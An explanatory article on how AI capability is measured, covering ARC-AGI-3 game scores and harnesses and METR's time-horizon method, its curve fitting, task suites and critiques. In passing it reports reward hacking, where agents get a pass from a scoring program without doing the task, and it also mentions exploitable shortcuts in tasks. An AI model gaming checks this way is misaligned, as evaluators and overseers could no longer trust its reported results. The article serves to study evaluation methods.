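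These scores are from the semi-private games, which the foundation doesn't publish but has to send to companies' servers when it tests their models. It keeps another 55 games fully private for the competition. Scores on the public games mean much less. To demonstrate this, the foundation released software that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human solutions.

The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The rise from 1% to about 60% therefore probably has more to do with models understanding more of the games than with gradual gains in efficiency. Before launch, the foundation had expected that models that finished a game would still need many more actions than people.

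### What the harness changes

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model sees and remembers. In the standard harness, every model gets the same short prompt and can carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The provider's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model doesn't run out of space.

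OpenAI had drawn attention to this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two features roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with its technical set-up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation replied that a standard harness without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. The foundation now publishes both scores.

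The harness can affect a model's score more than the amount of reasoning does. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning turned off, but only 62.7% in the standard harness with reasoning at the maximum. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, the rise from Sol to Astra was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for two months.

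Chollet argues that a truly general system shouldn't need special help with a new task, since ordinary people don't. This is a strong objection to harnesses designed for particular games. In one early test, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model still scored 0% on another. The foundation also built a harness with as much human insight into the games as possible. It scores 95.3% on the public games on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, but that skill clearly came from the developers' knowledge of the games.

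The objection is much weaker against the provider's adapter, which contains no advice about the games and uses features available to any developer. People also remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies under identical conditions.

The models rank in a different order under the two harnesses. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by about 2 points with the adapter but trails it by 11 with the standard harness.

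### Counting actions beyond the cap

The capped score is close to its maximum, but models can still reduce the number of actions they take. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. On a level with exactly that reduction, it would take about 48 actions for every 100 by the median person, which would score 429% without the cap and 115% with it. If a later model took 40 actions instead of 48, its capped score on that level would be the same, but the raw count would show the improvement.

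The cap prevents a single level from dominating a game's score. In the foundation's example, people need 20 actions to complete a level and a system finds an exploit that takes 2. Without a cap, that level would be worth 10,000%. Other methods, such as reporting the median ratio across levels, would limit outliers without discarding all differences above human level.

The raw count also has a limit, the fewest actions needed to finish. The foundation estimates how many actions each game takes for someone who already knows the rules. If this is 20 for a level where the median person takes 60, a system that uses 51.7% fewer actions than that person takes 29 and can save at most 9 more. Some of those 9 may be unavoidable, because a new player has to try a few things to discover the rules. A system that finished in 21 might have made a lucky guess.

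Nobody can say exactly how few actions a perfect new player would need, because that depends on which rules the player considers likely before starting. Choosing the weights in universal intelligence raises the same question. Longer games with more to discover would leave more room to improve.

Action counts have a true zero, so their ratios are meaningful, but a system that uses half as many actions as another isn't necessarily twice as intelligent. Going from 60 actions to 30 might only require avoiding careless moves, while going from 24 to 22 might require a much better guess about the rules. The count is therefore better treated as an ordinal measure of ability, and only when the systems play the same set of games.

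People aren't essential to this measurement, because a computer can count actions and recognise a win. The human baseline only puts games of different lengths on a common scale. The estimated minimum number of actions could do that instead, with perfect play at the top of the scale. In the example, the median person would score 20/60, or 33%, and the model 20/29, or 69%.

The foundation could then also drop its rule that people must be able to finish every game, usually within about 20 minutes, and include games too hard for anyone. But finding the minimum would be harder in those games, and people would still have to decide what kinds of games to include.

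### What the action count leaves out

The foundation describes action efficiency as a single number that stands in for several resources, including data, time, computation and risk. It covers data and risk fairly well, since a player who takes fewer actions sees less of the game and has fewer chances to lose, but it doesn't cover computation. A system could build a model of the game, search through a million possible sequences of moves internally and then play the best one, and only the moves it played would count.

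GPT-6 Astra did something similar when the foundation let it write and run code. In the maze game, it wrote one program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the patrols. The foundation excludes these results from its comparison with people because the human players had no such tools.

This isn't a flaw if the aim is to measure how much a system learns from each observation, which is close to what Chollet calls experience in his formula. He lists computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency, but leaves them out of the formula. Two systems with the same action count might still differ a thousandfold in how much computation they use.

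The foundation reports cost separately from the score. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. Human players cost about $13 per game attempted, mostly for their time. The energy their brains used, priced as electricity, would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. People were much cheaper by either measure, even though the model needed fewer actions.

More reasoning can cost less, though. In the standard harness, Astra's run with no reasoning cost $49,791, while its run with maximum reasoning cost $26,098. Presumably the model wasted fewer moves when it reasoned more, so it needed fewer turns.

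The most serious omission from the action count is pretraining. Chollet's formula counts both priors and experience against a system, but the action count includes only experience within the game. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games to limit the advantage from priors, so only core knowledge should help. But a model trained on the code and descriptions of thousands of video games has probably still learned something useful. Adults who have played a few games probably have too, but from far less material.

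A company could also train a model on large numbers of imitation ARC-AGI-3 games. The model would then need fewer actions in the real games, because it would have gained much of its experience in training, which the action count doesn't include. The foundation tries to discount scores from systems that developers have prepared specially for the test, but it can't see everything that went into a model's training. It hasn't accused OpenAI of training Astra this way. But the earlier tests are a reason not to treat a low action count as proof of efficient learning in Chollet's full sense.

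### Why a perfect score doesn't show AGI

OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the start of the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and cited its ARC-AGI-3 score as part of the case. The foundation called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It said it had warned at launch that saturating the test wouldn't prove that a system was AGI. Knoop wrote that there was not yet enough evidence of AGI.

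The foundation's main reason is that the games are a narrow sample. Their rules are fixed, nothing in them happens by chance, and each has a definite way to win, while many real problems have none of these features. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Doing well at 55 short games is evidence of this ability for similar games, but only weak evidence of it for skills such as running a laboratory.

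This definition also explains why each version of the test is designed with a human ceiling. The foundation aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and that gap closes once a model learns as efficiently as a person. The foundation plans to replace each version when models reach its ceiling. Faisal reports that it hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas as well as applying known ones.

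## Time horizons: measuring AI by how long a task takes a person

The ARC-AGI-3 games usually take people no more than about 20 minutes, so they show little about how AI systems handle long jobs. The evaluation group METR measures this with the 50% time horizon. It times tasks by how long they take a human expert, and the horizon is the task length at which METR predicts a system will succeed half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, and should do better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones.

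METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what rising benchmark scores meant for real work. Few people know what a 70% score on a programming benchmark implies, but most have some idea of what a colleague can do in an afternoon.

### What a two-hour horizon means

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI spends on it. People often misread it as how long an AI system can work on its own. When AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps) succeed at a task, they are typically several times faster than people. They write code more quickly, look up less and often get a program right in one go. An agent with a two-hour horizon might therefore take half an hour to finish a task that takes a person two hours. Running for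 a week without finishing anything would not raise an agent's horizon.

A large amount of work isn't necessarily a long task. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

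"Half the time" is an average over tasks that can differ a lot. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original set of tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user therefore can't tell from a task's length whether GPT-5 can do it.

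The expert is also new to the project. Someone who wrote the code might finish a task much faster than a freelancer who needs two hours, so a two-hour horizon is not equivalent to two hours of an experienced employee's work.

Finally, the headline figures cover only tasks with clear instructions and a result that a program can check, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar growth in other fields, but the time horizons differed in length. It expects a model's horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

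### Timing the people and running the agents

METR hires professionals to do the tasks under timed conditions. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of all n times. This gives one slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people finish in 2, 3 and 12 hours, the geometric mean is 4.2 hours, while the ordinary average is 5.7. If nobody was timed or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help.

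These lengths are rough. An analysis of repeated timings in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. The factor is four for estimates, so a task estimated at 8 hours could easily take a typical expert 2 hours or 32.

Next, METR connects the model to software that gives it tools, adjusts this set-up on a small separate group of tasks, and runs the resulting agent on the full set. The agent usually makes six or eight independent attempts at each task, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then uses automatic searches and human reviewers to look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a pass from the scoring program without doing the task as intended. An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

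### Fitting the curve

METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve resembles the one in item response theory, but the logarithm of human working time serves as the difficulty. If t is the task's length, h is the system's 50% horizon and b is the slope, the probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × log₂(h / t)))

The base-2 logarithm counts doublings. When the task is exactly as long as the horizon, the logarithm is 0 and P is one half. Each halving of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. METR writes the formula with a different logarithm, which rescales the slope but leaves the predictions unchanged.

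METR chooses the values of h and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It reduces the weight of similar tasks because they tend to give similar results, so a family of 16 related tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

To estimate the uncertainty, METR draws random samples from its own task families, tasks and attempts, allowing repeats, and refits the curve to each sample. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons is the 95% confidence interval, which shows roughly how much the estimate might change with a different set of similar tasks.

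METR fits each model separately, so a new model's results can't change an older model's horizon. ADeLe's ability scores share this advantage. But METR's method works only as well as human time predicts difficulty for AI systems, and it predicts this unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI systems than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

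### A worked example

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 1-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2 and the probability of success is 1 / (1 + 0.30), or 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, which gives 23%.

| Human working time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
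| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
| 64 hours | 8% |

METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve predicts success four times out of five. The odds of success there are 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is ln(4) / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon is four hours, the 80% horizon is about 48 minutes.

The slope matters a great deal to anyone who needs reliable results. Increasing it from 0.6 to 1 would leave the 50% horizon at 4 hours but raise the 80% horizon to 92 minutes. Real curves can be flatter than either. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in March 2026, but its 80% horizon was a little over an hour.

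Many users would want a 99% horizon, which in this example is about 71 seconds. METR doesn't report one because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could easily distort the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, since their trends are alike.

### From minutes to hours

The March 2025 paper covered models released since 2019 and found that the longest horizon among them had doubled about every seven months, a 3.3-fold increase each year. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

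In January 2026, METR released a new version called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Tasks of 8 hours or more went from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. It also ran 14 of the models again on the new set. For some of them, the horizons in minutes were:

| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval, version 1.1 |
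|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| OpenAI o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and GPT-4's fell by 35%, even though neither model had changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the different tasks and to chance. Because newer models' horizons tended to rise and older models' horizons tended to fall, the trend since 2023 became steeper, and its doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. The four-month doubling time that some news reports attribute to the original chart is closer to the 131-day figure.

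The additional long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

### The suite runs out of hard tasks

This improvement didn't last long. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and METR estimated its horizon at 11 hours and 59 minutes, after correcting a mistake that had made all its curves slightly too flat. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. No task was over 30 hours long, so the upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task.

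Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the leading horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours. She decided that her forecast had been much too low, though she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

METR's own checks show that a few results could move that figure. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine learning problems in which the agent has to make something run better. Opus 4.6 solved one that Opus 4.5 had never solved, and did so every time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate because the model is also very good at similar problems elsewhere.

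Easy tasks can distort the estimate too. When METR took the results for Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now better. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve. Removing them made the curve steeper, so it dropped to 50% at a shorter task length. Failures on 5-minute tasks would have had much less influence if there had been plenty of tasks about 12 hours long.

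In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The suite was close to saturation because it had too few long tasks, not because the model had reached a limit of human performance. People can work on a single project for months.

### The November 2026 update

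METR responded by adding longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses new tasks that would take a person up to 200 hours. It estimates that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. The update also includes a separate capability index.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means that horizons grow about tenfold each year. At 4.9 months they would grow about fivefold, and at 2.1 months more than fiftyfold. The results are therefore good evidence that horizons are still growing very quickly, but they leave a lot of doubt about how long the best models' horizons will be in a year.

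*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it matches the top of the range Cotra gave in January, when she put the chance of a higher figure at 20%. By March, she was guessing that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The new tasks differ from the old ones, so we can't tell from this comparison which forecast was better.

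### Why longer tasks help

If a system completes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond them, as Zhou and colleagues did for ability scores above 5. The estimated time horizon then depends heavily on the curve's slope.

Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take 8 hours and a system solves 77% of them. Its horizon is 32 hours if the slope is 0.6, 65 hours if the slope is 0.4, and 20 hours if the slope is 0.9. If the suite also included many 32-hour tasks, METR could check directly whether the system solved about half of them.

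Longer tasks also separate strong systems from one another. Suppose two systems have horizons of 32 and 64 hours, both with a slope of 0.6:

| Human working time | System with 32-hour horizon | System with 64-hour horizon | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% | 97% | 2 points |
| 8 hours | 77% | 86% | 9 points |
| 45 hours | 43% | 58% | 15 points |

The gap between these systems is more than seven times as large on 45-hour tasks as on 1-hour tasks, where a couple of faulty questions could hide it.

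The new tasks may not keep the measure useful for long. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a leading horizon of 40 hours would reach 200 hours in about eight months. The measure would probably become unreliable sooner, since the previous suite did so at 16 hours, roughly half the length of its longest tasks. Half the length of the longest new tasks is about 100 hours, which the leading models would reach in less than five months.

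### What long tasks cost

Each extension to longer tasks costs more than the last. Lee estimates that timing one programmer on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, or $50 an hour. At that rate, a 200-hour task would cost $10,000 per person. Three timings for each of 30 such tasks would cost $900,000, and only successful attempts count towards a task's length.

Writing the tasks is also difficult. A good long task can't split into independent pieces or depend on insider knowledge, and a program must be able to check the result. In preparing Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed or revised 68 of the original 170 tasks. Some had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or shortcuts that an agent could exploit, and others needed a new estimate of how long they take people.

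According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks used to measure the first time horizons took people 8 hours or less. In March, Cotra doubted that her colleagues could write enough new, similar software tasks to keep up with the models until the end of the year.

METR produced much longer tasks by November, but Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Estimating saves a great deal of money but is somewhat less accurate. Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but shared errors don't. If METR's estimators consistently guessed twice the true length for long tasks but not for short ones, horizons in the upper range would come out about twice as long as they should. That would look like an extra 3.6 months of progress.

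An error that affected every task equally would do less harm, because it would change all the horizons by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) also found this when reanalyzing METR's earlier data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*.

### Work that a program can't check

Among the new tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found weaker performance on the costlier ones. The models' judgment also appears to be worse than experts' when feedback is slow or unclear. This matters because the update is about AI systems doing AI research, where people often have to choose a direction long before they know whether it will work.

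Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgment tasks, based on reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models made some progress on evaluation design. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Evidently, the recent models are not yet good enough to produce an evaluation that METR would use. OpenAI reported a similar weakness that week, saying that its models do worse on real tasks from its own employees than on METR's original ones.

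One possible reason for the gap is the way companies train these models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and METR's original tasks all had this property. A long horizon on such tasks might therefore overstate what a model can do in research that takes a person just as long but is harder to check.

Judgment tasks also bring back the human ceiling set by a test's judges, because METR's researchers may fail to recognise an evaluation design better than any they would have thought of. Models are still too weak at designing evaluations for this to matter much. A more immediate problem is that METR has only a few judgment tasks, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

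## Whether human time can measure tasks beyond human reach

The argument that a time horizon has no upper limit, because a longer task is always possible, depends on three assumptions. Every task must have a human completion time, even a task that is too hard for almost everyone. Longer tasks must be harder for AI systems. And each doubling of task length must represent about the same gain in ability, or the size of a jump in the horizon would mean little.

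### Tasks without a human time

Someone has to finish a task before anyone can measure how long it takes. If mathematicians have tried to prove a conjecture for a century without success, the proof might take another 50 years, or people might never find it however long they had. Someone could still estimate the time, but nobody could check the estimate.

A working life also limits what one person can finish. At 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, a career lasts 80,000 hours. A system with a 40-hour horizon would need 11 doublings to reach that length, which would take a little over three years at METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months per doubling.

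Teams can finish larger projects, but then it becomes unclear what counts as one task. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share a one-hour job such as debugging a failing test, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is fairly easy to divide, and a project that takes years of work should almost always be divided. She suspects most big software projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. A mathematician's year of work on one hard conjecture might be a single year-long task.

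If she is right, a system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the work. Its horizon would jump from weeks to years with little gain in ability. Cotra doubts this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

Her colleague Tom Cunningham proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need. A hundred independent one-week jobs would count as about one week, while a conjecture that took a hundred mathematicians a year to settle would count as a year. This seems closer to what people mean by difficulty. But the measurement would depend on the size of the team, and timing a large team on a benchmark task would be extremely expensive.

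Another problem is that METR calculates a task's length only from the people who succeed. Suppose five experts try a task. Two finish, in 4 and 9 hours, and three give up after 10. The task's length is then 6 hours, the geometric mean of 4 and 9, even though most of the experts would have needed more than 10. METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. In a reanalysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler found that including failed attempts raises AI systems' horizons by 28–47%.

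This matters more as tasks get harder. If only one expert in a thousand can do a task, its length is the time that expert takes. An hour near the top of the scale would then represent the work of a much better expert than an hour near the bottom. ErnestScribbler says this bias could change the doubling time, but couldn't test this without more data from METR about the people it timed.

Many of the times are also only estimates. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, report that 29% of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 had no valid human timing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that one group of machine learning tasks in the suite has an eight-hour budget. People may have needed more or less time than that to complete them.

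### Comparing AI with people who also fail

The 50% horizon applies the same 50% success threshold to an AI system at every task length, but people can't meet that threshold at every length either. A curve fitted to METR's human attempts predicts that people would complete only about 3% of one-month tasks. One proposed alternative is the longest task length at which an AI system is more reliable than the people METR hired. For GPT-5 this was 4.5 hours, while its 50% horizon on the same tasks was 2.3 hours.

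To find this length, one fits a logistic curve to the human attempts and another to the AI's, and calculates where they cross. Suppose that on one-hour tasks, people succeed 50% of the time and the AI 80%, and that the slope of the human curve is 0.4 per doubling. The result then depends on the AI's slope:

| AI's slope | AI's 50% horizon | Length at which people become more reliable |
|---|---|---|
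| 0.70 | 3.9 hours | 25 hours |
| 0.50 | 6.8 hours | 1.7 years |
| 0.45 | 8.5 hours | 25,000 years |
| 0.40 | 11 hours | Never |

Years here means years of continuous work. When the curves have nearly equal slopes, a tiny change in either one moves their crossing point a long way.

For example, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon came out at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years without a break, based on tasks that took people at most 30 hours. The analyst who proposed the measure warned against taking the figure literally. METR considers its human success rates weak evidence because the participants had too little incentive to succeed. When the analyst assumed that better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the model's horizon fell to 36 minutes.

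The 444 billion minutes therefore suggest that Claude had roughly caught up with METR's paid participants on the tasks available, but they aren't evidence of what it could do in 840,000 years. The measure can't go much further. Once a system is more reliable than people at every task length, the curves never cross and its horizon is infinite, and so is the horizon of any better system. Measuring the horizon at a fixed success rate, such as 50%, avoids this human ceiling.

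### Why longer tasks might be harder

In METR's original announcement of the measure, Bloom and colleagues wrote that AI agents often seemed to have the skills for each step of a task but had trouble stringing many steps together. If that is the main reason agents fail, length should remain a good guide to difficulty, because a longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong.

As *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues, a horizon curve can't show whether this explanation is correct. Suppose system A always solves half of the four-hour tasks and never solves the other half, while system B has a 50% chance of solving any of them on each attempt. Both have a 50% success rate, but A fails because it lacks something that particular tasks require, while B fails because it makes occasional slips. Distinguishing them requires repeated attempts at the same tasks.

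METR does have systems attempt each task repeatedly, and the results look more like system A. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a system's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, while a model based only on task length predicted about 60%. Random slips during long tasks therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The time a task takes humans still predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks as a whole, but less well elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian cite two earlier studies, one on video understanding and one on a broad range of economically relevant tasks, that found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success. METR also found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where an agent had to operate a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks. A system could have a horizon of weeks in programming and still fail at a task that takes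 an office worker ten minutes.

The time a task takes people also depends on their tools. Adding 10,000 numbers by hand would take about 14 hours at five seconds each, but a person with a spreadsheet could do it in a minute. The spreadsheet shortens the task for people without making the addition any easier for a computer. METR gives people and agents similar tools, which makes the comparison fair at the time. But as people's tools improve, an hour of expert work will cover more than it does now.

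### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from which systems solved it. They also fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time, requiring only that difficulty never fall as human time increases.

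The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, which supports METR's assumption there. But it is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that a half-hour task in this suite is barely harder for AI systems than a two-minute one.

Suppose each doubling of human time normally adds one unit of difficulty, but only a quarter of a unit in the flat stretch. Within that stretch, a system that gains one unit of ability could go from a 2-minute horizon to a 32-minute one. Beyond it, the same gain would only take a system from one hour to two. METR's chart would show four doublings in the first case and one in the second, though ability improved by the same amount.

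Nguyen and Fithian then predicted results for groups of tasks they had left out when fitting their models. Their models did better than the straight-line version on all 12 scoring measures. Most of the improvement in prediction was for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest systems the methods gave nearly the same results. So the flat stretch doesn't cast much doubt on the horizons of recent AI systems, but it does mean that AI systems needed less improvement to get from a few minutes to half an hour than the chart suggests.

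Their analysis also partly supports METR's chart. Item response theory gives each system an ability score that isn't in minutes or hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in human time are wrong.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability is a true interval scale, on which equal steps in score are equal steps in capability. An ability score may come close for success on these tasks, but equal gains in it don't show equal gains in general capability.

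Nobody knows what the curve looks like for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the straight line to continue, and think it could become unusually flat or steep. Cotra's argument about dividing up large projects gives one reason to expect another flat stretch. If a six-month project is only slightly harder for AI than a three-week one, horizons will rise sharply when systems reach that range, and the chart will exaggerate their progress.

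Past results don't show how fast horizons will grow either. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. They fit about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts were very different.

### The trend is safer than the hours

METR's calculation treats each human time as exact. ErnestScribbler tested how much this matters by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and the doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which puts METR's 131-day figure between about 118 and 144 days.

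The horizons are less certain. Including the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by only 14%, but those intervals don't account for an error that shifts all the times in the same direction. If METR's participants were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as one person usually differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then really be 5 or 28 hours. An error of that size equals 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at 131 days per doubling. This matters for judging whether a model can do a typical expert's day of work.

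### Success on real work

Data from inside AI companies gives some idea of how agents perform on tasks that lack the clear instructions and automatic checks of METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without anyone intervening. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

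That is much lower than METR's results suggest. A model with a 40-hour horizon and a curve slope of 0.6 should succeed at about 91% of tasks in the middle of that range.

More than half of successful tasks of four to eight hours required at least one intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Success depended heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports a 79% success rate for checking on training runs but a 75% failure rate for complex programming related to inference, the process of running a trained model.

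In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do. He compares the companies' internal results with time horizons that others inferred from models' scores on a capability index. For the same models at 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as the one he estimates from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one he estimates from Google's.

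The gap is larger if we use the best model from any company. Naam gives an inferred 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading model on September 1. That is 133 times his central estimate for real work for OpenAI, about 12 minutes, and 177 times his estimate for Google, about 9 minutes.

Naam blames this partly on benchmark designers' need for tasks that a program can mark, which leaves out messier work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, found that progress had sped up on three measures, but it notes that these were mostly about programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress on other kinds of work may therefore not have sped up as much.

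One of the three objections Naam lists to his argument is that the capability index may be the wrong measure. This is reasonable, because his main comparison is with horizons inferred from index scores rather than horizons METR measured directly. If the inferred horizons are too long, the inference may be at fault rather than METR's tests.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam says Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, so outsiders can't check. Even if Anthropic is ahead, its lead wouldn't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, which are for OpenAI's and Google's own models.

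The third is that some real tasks are impossible, perhaps because the request makes no sense or the agent lacks access to a file it needs. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, that alone would make its 80% horizon about five times shorter. If more than 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its suite, so this could explain part of the gap, though the full gap is a factor of 33.

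The 80% horizon is also a weak basis for comparison. METR warns that its 80% and 50% horizons aren't fully independent, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. Getting better at long tasks can even shorten an agent's 80% horizon, because it flattens the fitted curve.

This may matter for Naam's claim that real-world progress is much slower than forecast, which he bases on OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October. The rise from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests faster progress. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, that rise equals about 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months, which is close to METR's trend. This calculation is rough because the real slope is unknown and the mix of tasks may have changed.

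Naam is probably right that horizons measured on tidy tasks greatly overstate how much work a company can hand over to AI. His case that progress is slow looks weaker. A system could be well past human level on METR's tasks and still need frequent help with an ordinary afternoon of research work, and a single horizon in hours would not show this difference.

### Measures that aren't in human hours

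People at METR have expected for some time that human hours would stop being a practical measure. In an April 2026 discussion of *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a commenter apparently from METR predicted that tasks would get exponentially harder to build and time as they got longer. They would also become less realistic, because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't self-contained. The commenter wrote that at some point it wouldn't be worth keeping the time horizon in its original form.

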